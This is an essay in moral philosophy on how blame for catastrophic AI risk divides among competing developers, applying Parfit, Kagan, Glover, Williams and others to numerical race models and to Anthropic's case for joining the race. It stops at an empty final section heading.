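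Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argues that blame depends on what each person had reason to believe. If X and Y fire at the same moment by coincidence, each expects to kill, and we can explain why each is to blame without mentioning the other. If they agreed beforehand, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. In the remaining case, each is certain, without any agreement, that the other will fire, and Parfit thinks blame then depends on their motives. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) takes the firmer view that if others are certain to cause the harm whatever one person does, that person achieves nothing by holding back, and the fault lies with the others.

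AI developers are rarely that certain about one another. Parfit adds that a person who cares about the results should hold back if doing so can't make things worse and there is any chance that enough others will hold back too. That argument applies to every developer in Race 2, but not to A in Race 4, where the risk would rise if A withdrew.

### A small chance of tipping the balance

A developer that probably makes no difference may still have a small chance of making a very large one. Kagan (2011) uses this point in *Do I Make a Difference?* to answer the general claim that one person's act makes no difference. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens suffer on farms, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore the suffering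 of one chicken.

Kagan points out that a purchase makes a difference only if the total number of customers is an exact multiple of 25. In that case every customer makes a difference, not just the 25th. If exactly 75 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the third order by staying away. If 67 do, none of them could have prevented the second order, because more than 50 people bought a chicken. A customer who knows nothing about the total should put the chance of an exact multiple at 1 in 25, so the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken.

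The same reasoning applies to a race. Suppose five developers, including developer A, are each deciding whether to let their AI systems carry out research without human checks. The world can cope if one or two do it, but if three or more do, the chance of human extinction rises by 10 percentage points. A's decision changes the risk only if exactly two of the other four go ahead. If each of them independently has an even chance of doing so, the probability of exactly two is 6/16, or 37.5%. By going ahead, A adds 37.5% of 10 points, or 3.75 points, to the expected risk.

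Now suppose that each of the others is 90% likely to go ahead. The probability that exactly two do so is 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or about 4.9%, so A adds only about half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. A's decision would almost certainly change nothing, but in a world of eight billion people, that added risk is an expected loss of about 40 million lives. Parfit similarly argues that nuclear engineers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

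Kagan accepts one exception. If a customer knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens, the purchase changes nothing, so its expected effect on chickens is zero. A developer that knew three rivals had already gone ahead would be in the same position. So in Race 2, if B or C is certain to take part, Kagan's reasoning gives A no reason to hold back, even though A is a cause under the NESS test. The results differ because the NESS test concerns what produced the danger, while Kagan's reasoning concerns what A could have changed.

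Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this whole line of reply. One problem is that an act's expected effect need not equal the total harm divided by the number of people involved, even though it does in Kagan's butcher example. A butcher who always orders too much and throws away the surplus may hardly change his orders because of one sale. In the example of the five developers, an equal share of the 10 points would be 2 points each, but A's addition was nearly double that in one case and a quarter of it in the other. Using the method therefore requires a realistic estimate of what the other developers will do.

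The harmless torturers are a harder case for Kagan, because no single switch seems to have even a small chance of mattering. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. If we asked the victim "are you in pain?" at every setting, the answer would be no at the first and yes at the last. It must therefore change somewhere, and at that point one more switch makes a difference to how the victim feels. In a 2011 reply, Nefsky rejects this argument. If the boundary between mild discomfort and pain is vague, there may be no particular switch that takes the victim across it. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan, arguing that either many switches each make the pain slightly worse or a few make it much worse, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

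This dispute matters less for AI than for torture, because an AI system escaping its developer's control is a fairly definite event, unlike a slight increase in pain. A risk can also be real, and rise by very small amounts, without anybody noticing.

Nefsky's own solution drops an assumption that both sides share. *The Morality of Collective Harm*, Nefsky's dissertation, argues that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a voter who sees her vote as real progress towards electing Hillary Clinton, though she doesn't think it will decide the result. Nefsky (2017) develops the idea into a full account. Roughly, an act helps if it could be part of what brings the outcome about and if, at the time of the act, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

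Parfit's example of thirsty men in a desert shows when a small contribution helps. Volunteers pour pints of water into a cart that will carry the water to the men. One pint gives each man at most a drop, but it helps as long as the cart might not get enough. Once the cart is full, another pint overflows.

For harm, the same account would make a developer's timing important. Before anyone in Race 2 discovers the dangerous technique, each developer's work helps bring the danger about, because the discovery might not happen if too few look for it. After the technique has spread to everyone, discovering it again adds nothing to the danger. Kagan's method would often draw the line in the same place, since a developer can change the odds only while the outcome is still open. Fanciullo objects to Nefsky's account in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, and its title suggests the worry that it isn't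 clear why helping should matter if the outcome will be the same anyway.

Nefsky's account is most useful for problems with huge numbers of people. Suppose a million consumers each have an even chance of buying a product, and some harm follows if more than half of them do. The chance that one purchase determines whether the harm occurs is less than a tenth of 1%, and it is far smaller if a clear majority is likely to buy the product or likely not to. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky argues that the expected-effect approach implies either that individuals have no obligation to cut their everyday emissions or that they have an implausibly strict one.

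A strict obligation is much easier to accept for a company that may be adding half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. There are only a few leading developers, and each is large and can change the odds. They also watch one another closely, so one developer's decision to hold back may change what the others do. Kagan notes that even a chicken buyer's influence on other people may be decisive. The expected-effect approach is therefore usually the best guide to what a developer in a race should have done. The NESS test is still needed to identify the causes of a danger that several developers were each certain to create.

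### Harm through a rival's choice

Much of a developer's effect on the risk comes from how other companies respond to it. Suppose developer A releases its models faster, developer B cuts its safety testing to keep up, and B's system then causes a disaster. A might argue that it did not cause the disaster because B freely chose to cut its testing.

*Causal Superseding* describes an 1870 case, *Carter v. Towne*, in which a court accepted an argument of this kind. A seller had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller was not the cause of the injuries, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. By the same reasoning, B's carelessness would clear A.

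Wright and Puppe would separate two questions that the court treated as one. The seller was plainly a cause, since without the sale there would have been no gunpowder to find. Whether a later event should relieve the seller of responsibility is a question of fairness, and in their view it does so only if it was highly unexpected. If B had responded to A's release by bombing A's data centre, A could reasonably say that nobody would have expected it. But Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model predicted that developers would cut tests to keep up. Any developer that excuses its own haste by pointing to its rivals also admits that haste spreads, so it can hardly be surprised when they hurry too.

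Kaiserman, writing about criminal law, goes further and would base guilt on contributing to a harm, even if the contribution ran through another person's actions. Taken alone, this idea would spread blame too widely. If the police refuse to pay a ransom and the kidnapper kills the hostage, the refusal contributed to the death, but few people would say the police did wrong. Likewise, a developer that tests its systems properly and outpaces its rivals because its engineers are better may put pressure on B without being at fault.

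Wright and Puppe describe another legal limit, under which a wrongdoer is responsible only for harm that comes from the risk that made the conduct wrong. If A skipped its own tests to release a model early, this was wrong partly because it pressured rivals to do the same, so B's cuts to testing fall within the risk that A took. This doesn't excuse B, which could have kept its tests and released later.

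In Race 3, the other developers raise each developer's own risk from 5% to about 11%. If a rival's free choice always broke the chain of causation, A would be responsible only for the 11% from its own systems. If it doesn't always break the chain, A is also a cause of the increases in B's and C's risk.

The connection is harder to prove in a real case. Wright and Puppe warn that it is often difficult to show that one reason among many was a cause of a decision. B may have cut its testing because of A's release, but also because investors wanted revenue or computing power had become expensive. Under the NESS test, A's release was a cause if it completed some set of B's actual reasons that was sufficient for the cut, even if it was neither the only reason nor a decisive one. But outsiders seldom know what B's reasons were. An internal message that gave a rival's release as a reason would be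 good evidence.

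## Judging the defence that someone else would build it

A developer may accept that it is a cause of the risk but reply that someone else would have built the same thing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this replacement defence in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In one of Glover's examples, a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would do better without the research but says, truthfully, that another scientist would take the job if they refused it. Glover points out that this reply would excuse almost any wrong, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

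Supporters of arms sales use the same defence. According to *They say*, a guide from the British group Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), they argue that if Britain refused to sell weapons, plenty of less responsible countries would, and Britain would lose whatever restraints it can impose. That argument combines three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What it offers | What a developer would have to show |
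|---|---|---|
| Holding back would change nothing | An excuse | Someone else would have created the same danger just as soon |
| The replacement would be worse | A justification | A more dangerous developer would have taken its place |
| Taking part lowers the total risk | A justification | The total is lower with the developer than without it, counting its effects on rivals |

A justification shows that an act was right, or at least permissible. An excuse reduces the agent's blame for an act that was still wrong in some way. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital has a justification, and one who speeds because the speedometer has just broken has an excuse.

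### Holding back would change nothing

In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, thought its origin hardly mattered, because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. Politicians offer it as a justification, but it gives no reason to make the sale and at most removes one reason not to.

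A case that Christensen takes from the philosopher Victor Tadros illustrates this. A soldier is about to kill a villager, and offers a traveller called Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, yet it would surely be wrong for Jim to accept. In the original version, from *Utilitarianism for and against* (Williams, 1973), soldiers are about to kill twenty people but will spare nineteen if Jim kills one. Many people think Jim may do that, because he would save nineteen lives. A developer whose only defence is that a rival would have created the same danger is like Jim in the jellybean case, because it doesn't claim to have saved anyone.

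The comparison is harsh in that Jim means to kill the villager, whereas an AI developer doesn't want a catastrophe and gains nothing from one. Christensen accepts that many arms exporters likewise only foresee the harm, but suggests another objection that doesn't depend on intention. The exporters treat other people's bad situation, including somebody else's willingness to arm their oppressors, as a chance to make money. A funeral director also makes money from misfortune, but does so by easing it.

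Even as an excuse, the claim depends on what the developer knew when it acted. Christensen imagines an exporter who sells weapons despite evidence that nobody else is offering them on the same terms, and later learns that other suppliers were. The sale made no difference, but the exporter is still at fault because it had good reason to think it would. In another of Christensen's cases, the evidence does show that a sale will make no difference, but the official who approves it is also at fault for never looking at that evidence. So a developer that says its rivals would have built the same system should be able to produce an assessment of those rivals that it made beforehand.

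Such an assessment will often show that the replacement would have been incomplete. Kuhn notes in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms hire every qualified person they can find, so someone who joins one doesn't keep anybody else out. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once promoted the idea that another person would usually do your job if you didn't. But Todd (2015) explains in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* that it now gives the idea less weight, partly because a skilled job often stays empty if someone turns it down. Christensen adds that an extra arms seller can push down prices, so a brutal government can buy more weapons.

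An AI company is partly replaceable. If it closed, its rivals would probably hire many of its engineers and buy the chips it had ordered. But they might not attract all the investors who entered the field because of its success, and they would no longer have to keep up with its releases.

A large developer also influences others by what it refuses to do. Glover thinks such side effects are the best answer to the weapons scientist. A scientist who turns the job down on principle may make the work a little less respectable, and can criticise those who do it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist may have almost no influence, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. The leading AI developers are in Russell's position. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to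 choose the same way, as in a run on a currency. An AI race can work like this, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country or company that races makes its opponents more likely to race. A leader would therefore find it harder than a small follower to prove that holding back would change nothing.

The strength of this defence also depends on how soon someone else would build the system. Suppose a dangerous system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if someone built it today, and each year of preparation by governments and safety researchers would cut the remaining risk by a quarter. If developer A holds back and a rival builds the system next month, the risk is still about 19.5%. If the rival needs three years, the risk falls to about 8.4%. In both cases A could truthfully say that someone else would have built it, but in the second case A would more than double the risk by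 going first.

Followers can copy the leader, so the time they take to catch up is a poor guide to how long someone else would have taken to build the same system without the leader. Small speedups can also add up. If ten advances each build on the last, and each comes a month earlier than it would have without the company that made it, the world loses ten months of preparation, although each company can say it brought things forward by only a month. Delay isn't always safer, though, because a less careful developer may use the time to catch up.

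### A worse replacement

Williams's best-known example of this claim is the case of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He has poor health and small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides, and that the job would otherwise go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research more enthusiastically.

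Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, so a utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks many people would doubt this because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do, and he thinks utilitarians cannot account for that idea. Glover is less sympathetic to it, and thinks people who refuse to take part in something bad, whatever happens, may be keeping their own hands clean while other people suffer as a result.

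Glover has the better case here, at least for AI. If a company really could halve the risk of extinction by taking a more reckless company's place, few of the people at risk would want it to stay out for the sake of its integrity. Williams's idea still matters for blame, because the company would be responsible for its own systems in a way that it wouldn't be for a rival's.

But an AI developer is seldom in George's position. If George takes the laboratory's one job, the other chemist doesn't get it, whereas a company that enters an AI race usually joins its rivals without replacing any of them. In that case, being safer than its rivals is not enough to make the world safer.

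Suppose that only the first very powerful system matters, and that it carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if A builds it and 30% if any rival does. If A enters and has a one in four chance of coming first, the total risk falls from 30% to about 26%. A is twice as safe as its rivals, but its entry removes less than 4 percentage points of risk. Now suppose that the extra competition makes the rivals cut their testing, which raises their risk from 30% to 36%. The total is then nearly 31%, higher than if A had stayed out. If the rivals still build their own systems after A has won, the total is higher again.

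Williams thinks George can also ignore the example he sets, because George isn't in a public enough position for others to follow him, but a leading AI company is. Williams notes that people often follow an example even when their own situation is different. A careful company may therefore encourage a careless one to use the same argument to justify entering the race.

Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, that OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI. Each group may have been sincere, but each new company added a competitor.

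*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Savior's Trap", in which each developer thinks its rivals are less safe, feels a moral duty to get there before them, and so speeds up the race. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues for cases where any member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose five groups are thinking of founding an AI company, and any new company would raise the total risk. If each group has an independent one in four chance of wrongly concluding that it would lower the risk, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%.

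Governments can reason in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk above 10% of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival state. They would need good evidence about the rival to justify that. Häggström thinks people who point to China tend to forget that its leaders are probably no keener than American leaders to destroy the world. This is a fair point about motives, but a government can cause a disaster without intending to.

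### If every developer uses the same defence

In Race 2, any one of three developers is enough to create a 20% risk, so each can truthfully say that the risk would have been 20% without it. The most serious objection to this replacement defence is that accepting it as a complete defence would leave nobody to blame for a danger that would disappear if all three stopped.

A common reply to this defence is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover doubts that this helps. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that the question must describe the act fully, including the fact that someone else would otherwise do it. For AI, the question would become "what if every developer built only what a rival would have built anyway?", and nothing would change if they did. Leaving out the rivals can be dangerous, because a country that disarms as if every other country were doing so may be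 destroyed.

A better answer is that the defence works for a developer in Race 2 only if the others really would continue whatever it did. The three developers together can't say that someone else would have created the danger, because there is nobody else. So a developer that uses this defence honestly must be willing to stop if the others do. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who used to work at OpenAI, makes this point with the American project to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War. A person who joined it only to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first should have wanted to stop once Hitler was no longer likely to build one.

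The objection also has a limit, because a defence can be true of one developer and false of another. Everyone arrested after a brawl can claim self-defence, but that is no reason to convict the person who really was attacked. In Race 4, all three developers would say that the world is safer with them in the race. That claim should be checked for each of them, and it is true only of the careful developer, which lowers the total risk while the other two raise it.

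Checking a developer's claim that it lowers the risk may not settle everything, because the claim can be true of every developer at once. Suppose developers inspect one another's work, so that one alone would create a 40% risk, two would create 30% and three would create 20%. Each of the three can then correctly say that it lowers the risk by 10 points, given that the other two are there. Yet together they have created a 20% risk that didn't have to exist. Each is therefore justified in staying while the other two stay, but not in refusing an agreement under which all three would leave.

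### Anthropic's argument for taking part

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives the fullest recent version of the claim that a developer can lower the total risk by building AI itself (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and so is not fixed. Amodei concludes that a company which did these things well, and led others to do the same, could make the total risk lower than if that company had never existed.

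Amodei says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top". The company shares its safety methods and can also publish detailed analyses of the risks, which help society oversee the industry. Responsible practices attract talented staff, so other companies have a reason to adopt them. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

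Amodei says he does not mean that Anthropic should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which is a form of the defence that someone worse would otherwise build it. The two claims are in tension because a developer that wants to beat an authoritarian state has to go fast.

Amodei admits to a similar tension within the strategy, since a company that leads the field has more influence over its rivals' safety but also speeds the field up. He says that Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this, has surely made many mistakes, and has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He thinks the record supports the strategy overall. But he doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, so the claim that it has lowered the total risk is incomplete.

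Anthropic also hired the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has set out the case against it at length. He left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and thinks that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He doesn't believe that medical and economic benefits currently justify such a risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

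Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. When he imagines the industry without it, he feels worse about the future. Leading companies can do some useful work more easily than outsiders can, such as safety research on the most advanced models, and he expects Anthropic to do more of it than most. He is less sure of this than he would like to be.

Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should stop because that is the policy it would want every developer to follow. He answers that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't be part of a shared policy. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic should stop alone today. It is a weaker reason to reject an enforceable agreement, which could bind those competitors too, and Carlsmith supports efforts to reach one.

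Amodei calls a halt to AI development undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because of AI's great benefits and partly because he believes it can be built safely. If he is right about the benefits and the safety, Anthropic depends less on the defence that someone else would build it. But Carlsmith thinks nobody yet has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. If that is true, the argument from benefits fails, and Anthropic is left with only the claims about what other developers would do.

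Häggström's objection applies even if Anthropic does lower the total risk. He thinks companies probably keep building more powerful AI partly because of commercial pressure and the belief that "if we don't do it, then someone else will", but he says these reasons don't excuse it. He compares companies that act on them to players who always choose the selfish option in a game where everyone would gain from cooperating. He also thinks transforming society in this way without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everybody. Proper consent would need elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he sees none of that at present.

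Online critics of Anthropic also ask what principle would allow Anthropic to build such systems but forbid other companies from doing so. Some defenders reply that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critics answer that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Doctors do operate on unconscious patients without consent in emergencies, but members of the public can say what they want, and governments could ask them.

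People who had to choose between a 25% risk with a careful company in the race and a 30% risk without it would presumably choose 25%, so the consent objection doesn't show that the company makes anyone worse off. But many would prefer that nobody took the risk, and no single developer can offer them that choice. Lowering the risk may justify a company being in the race, but it doesn't give the company the right to decide for everyone that the race should go on. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and that in a wiser world nobody would allow Anthropic or its rivals to try.

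### Checking whether a developer lowered the risk

Nobody can observe the world as it would have been without Anthropic, so the evidence has to come from particular effects. The best evidence that a developer made its rivals safer would be the rivals' own records showing that they adopted a test or safeguard because of it, and would otherwise have done so much later or not at all. Amodei's account of the messages from new recruits is some evidence, but a rival can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Evidence that the developer sped its rivals up would include documents in which they cite its releases as a reason to hurry, and technical advances they copied from it. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic's researchers have sped up AI progress in the past, and mentions Amodei's work on OpenAI's early GPT models.

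The comparison also has to account for where Anthropic's employees would have worked if the company didn't exist. Many of its safety researchers might have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and made those companies more careful. Others might have gone into government or independent research. Carlsmith warns that, for this reason, it can be misleading to imagine today's industry with Anthropic simply removed.

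Developers know most about their own effects, but they have a strong interest in whether the defence holds. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) tested in experiments whether people would act more selfishly when someone else would take the opportunity if they didn't. People did not use this excuse where a social norm clearly condemned the selfish act, but they were more inclined to act selfishly where there was no such norm. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) claims only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. There is no settled norm against building very powerful AI, so developers may find the excuse more convincing than they should.

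Money can also affect individual judgements. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value, but admits that some risk of bias remains. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asks in a comment why he would accept shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe.

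Even a company's support for regulation is ambiguous evidence. In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous AI systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Sacrifices that bring no commercial advantage are more convincing, if outsiders can confirm what the company gave up. Carlsmith himself distrusts arguments for Anthropic that depend on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

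People who leave a company have less to gain from defending it. In *'Gambling with our lives'*, Huamani (2026) reported that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there, saying that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. The resignation shows that informed people disagree, but it isn't enough to establish what the total risk would be without the company. Independent evaluators inside a developer can judge how careful it is, but not what its rivals would otherwise have done. A public body with access to several developers' records would be better placed to judge that.

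Until someone makes such a comparison, a developer that claims to lower the total risk hasn't proved that it is justified. It may still have an excuse if it formed that belief honestly and on good evidence. Glover warns against confusing judgement of an act with judgement of the person who did it, since admirable people can make wrong decisions. A company that joined the race because it had good reason to think it would make the race safer deserves less blame than one that joined for the money, even if both raised the risk by the same amount. But the excuse lasts only while the company keeps testing its belief. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

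## Deciding whether blame divides among the developers

Suppose developer A accepts some blame because its conduct helped cause the risk and it had no good excuse for taking part. A may still ask for a smaller share of the blame because B and C did much the same thing. Unlike a developer that uses the replacement defence, A admits that it acted wrongly and argues that everyone who did so should split the blame.

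### The case for shrinking shares

One reason to agree with A is fairness. Suppose ten developers together create one danger. If critics blame each of them as heavily as they would blame a single company that had created the danger alone, the ten will receive ten times as much blame in total for the same danger. Blame also harms a company, for example by driving away customers and staff, and it seems hard on A to suffer all of that harm for something nine others helped to do.

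A can also appeal to limited control. A company with nine competitors has much less control over how dangerous its field is than a company with none, and people generally deserve less blame for things they could do less about. The philosopher Sara Bernstein gives an extreme example in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*. A hundred assassins each press a button, and any one of the buttons is enough to launch a missile that kills the victim. According to Bernstein, many people feel that the sheer number of assassins makes each of them less responsible.

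In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) start from a definition under which an agent's blame depends on how much it believed its action would raise the probability of a bad outcome. The blame is lower if avoiding the action would have required a significant sacrifice. They apply this definition to 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he thinks his own catch hardly matters. They all overfish, and the fish die out. Under the definition, each fisherman is almost blameless. Friedenberg and Halpern regard this as a problem with the definition, since the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

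The argument from control has some force, but the number of developers is a poor measure of control. In Race 1, where accidents are independent, A would add 10 percentage points to the risk if it were alone and 8.1 if B and C were already there, so its influence falls a little. In Race 3, where developers push one another to cut safety, A would add 5 points if it were alone and 15 if it joined the other two. Its influence rises because its haste pushes more companies to cut safety.

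Fairness is a better argument for dividing penalties among the developers than for dividing blame. If ten boycotts would be an excessive response to one danger, customers can treat developer A more leniently without concluding that its conduct was any better.

### Parfit's rescue missions

Parfit tested the idea of equal shares with examples about saving lives. In one, flood water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that brings them up. You are one of five volunteers. You could join the other four on the platform, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If each person on the platform gets an equal share of the credit, joining counts as saving 20 people and leaving as saving only 10, so you should join. But the other four would rescue the miners without you, so if you join, the ten people die and no additional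 miners are saved.

A defender of shares could subtract from your share whatever your joining takes away from the other rescuers' shares. Four rescuers would have saved 25 miners each, and five save 20 each, so your joining reduces the other four's shares by a total of 20. Subtracting that from your own share of 20 correctly gives a net contribution of zero.

Suppose now that there are only four volunteers, including you, and that you could save fifty other people by yourself. If you leave, the lift won't move and all hundred miners will die. Your share of the miners would be 25, which is less than 50, so even the corrected view implies that you should leave. But that would save fifty people instead of a hundred. To get the right answer, you would also have to count the 75 lives that the other three can save only if you join. That brings your total to 100, and each of the others also gets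 a total of 100, so the lives saved are no longer divided among you. Parfit concludes that you should instead compare what would happen if you joined with what would happen if you didn't.

The same mistake can make a serious harm look small. Suppose four suppliers each make one essential part of a weapon that will kill 100 people. One of them will either make its part or take a different contract that will kill 50. If we divide the weapon's deaths equally among the suppliers, making the part counts as 25 deaths and the other contract as 50, so making the part looks less harmful even though it leads to 50 more deaths.

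Equal shares would also reward a wrongdoer for finding accomplices. In Race 2, where any one developer is enough to create a 20% risk, a lone developer would bear all 20 points. If it helped two competitors start, its share would fall to less than 7 points, but no one would be safer. In Race 3, the third developer to enter would bear 10 points, although its entry raised the total by 15. The careful developer in Race 4 would bear about 8 points, although its presence lowers the total by 5.

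The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* treats the matter as settled, and its writer knows of no paper that has defended equal shares since Parfit. The post also raises an objection. Suppose four people could save a hundred lives by working together, or fifty each by working separately. If each gets credit for all hundred lives by joining the group, joining looks better than saving fifty, even though the four would save two hundred by splitting up. Parfit's answer to such cases is that someone who does the best thing given what the others are doing may still have failed to do what they ought, if they could have persuaded the group to do something better. Likewise, racing may be A's best response to B and C even if A ought to have persuaded both of them to stop.

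Parfit was asking what people should do, not how much to blame them afterwards. Someone could accept his arithmetic for decisions and still divide the blame by the number of contributors, but they would need a separate reason, and neither fairness nor limited control seems to provide one.

### The case for whole blame

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this kind of division in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). He thought talk of sharing responsibility makes people imagine a pie, with each person getting a smaller slice as more people arrive. But when two assassins hit the same victim with equally deadly bullets, each has done, known and intended exactly the same things as an assassin who shoots alone. If culpability depends on those things, each is as culpable as the lone assassin.

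Zimmerman thought the same even if the victim was so tough that it would take both bullets to kill them. Every shot depends on conditions the shooter doesn't supply, such as a clear line of fire. He saw no reason why the first assassin should be less responsible if one of those conditions was another person's shot.

It is hard to deny that a developer's blame for taking a risk stays the same when another developer takes the same risk. Suppose developer A releases a model knowing it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and learns a week later that developer B has done the same. Nobody would think that B's release made A's decision any more acceptable.

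However, a developer that is wholly to blame for its own choice isn't necessarily to blame for everything that happened. *Interconnected Blameworthiness* (Collins and de Haan, 2021) uses a distinction from Zimmerman's later work between the scope of blame, which is what a person is to blame for, and its degree, which is how much the person is to blame. Collins and de Haan think that a drunk driver who kills somebody and a drunk driver who doesn't are equally blameworthy, although only the first is to blame for a death. Similarly, A may be very much to blame for its own 10% risk without being to blame for B's.

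### Whether rivals are accomplices

The best-known argument for extending A's blame to what B does is Kutz's theory of complicity. Collins and de Haan quote his principle that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable both for what the other participants do and for the harm the group does together, whatever difference they made themselves. Kutz reasons that people who join a shared project express their own will through one another's actions. A getaway driver, for example, can truthfully say "we robbed the bank".

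AI developers, as rivals, don't share a project in that sense. Marathon runners also compete, but they have all agreed to the event, its rules and its finish line, and AI developers have made no such agreement. Developers may still share narrower projects. If A and B paid for a joint campaign against a safety-testing law, each would be accountable for the whole campaign under Kutz's principle.

Collins and de Haan think that Kutz's principle spreads blame too widely even among people who do share a project. They compare a looter who shyly follows others into shops that are already open with one who runs ahead shouting that the street is ripe for looting. On Kutz's account, both are to blame for the same things, although the one who shouted drew other people in. They also imagine three siblings who set out to protect a younger one from a bully. Two tell the bully off, but the eldest beats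 him up, which the other two didn't expect and didn't know the eldest could do. Kutz's principle would make all three accountable for the beating.

Collins and de Haan propose that the scope of a person's blame should depend on how closely the contributors are connected. This closeness depends on whether the contributors share intentions, how much they influence one another, and how much they know about both. If they are unconnected, each is to blame only for their own part, and if they are as closely connected as possible, each is to blame for the whole harm. Between these extremes, the parts they are to blame for overlap, so two people can both be to blame for something that one of them did.

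AI developers are somewhere in the middle. Their shared intentions are weak, rather like those of motorists who all prefer to drive and know that exhaust fumes do harm. But they strongly influence and closely watch one another. So if developer A's careless haste leads developer B to cut its safety tests, A is partly to blame for the cut, and B is still fully to blame. Collins and de Haan also count influence that somebody could reasonably have used to stop a harmful act but didn't, so a leading developer would be to blame for more things than a small one.

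### Whether blame could add up without limit

One objection to holding each developer fully to blame is that it seems to imply a thousand developers would deserve a thousand times as much blame as one. One reply is that blame doesn't add up. If ten witnesses each saw the whole of an accident, there was still only one accident. Another reply is that the total is larger, and should be, because ten people who each try to kill someone have made ten wicked decisions, even if only one person dies. The objection is much stronger when applied to compensation, because the total owed is fixed.

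Minor contributors are a harder problem for the whole-blame view. If everybody is fully to blame for the joint result, a small company that slightly hurried the race seems as culpable as the leader. Collins and de Haan offer a partial solution: the harm done by the group sets a range of blame, and each person's own conduct decides their place within it. In their example, which uses numbers they admit to inventing, stealing a wallet together might carry 1 to 20 units of blame, and taking part in a genocide 2,000 to 3,000. This explains why even the most enthusiastic wallet thief deserves less blame than somebody who culpably helps with a genocide.

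Their method gives a strange result for AI. Extinction would be worse than any genocide, so everyone who culpably contributed to the risk of it would start with a very high level of blame. A company whose mild carelessness added almost nothing to that risk would then be more to blame than a company that knowingly poisoned a town. A better range for a joint risk would start near zero, so that a small, mildly careless contribution could carry little blame.

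### The case for apportioned blame

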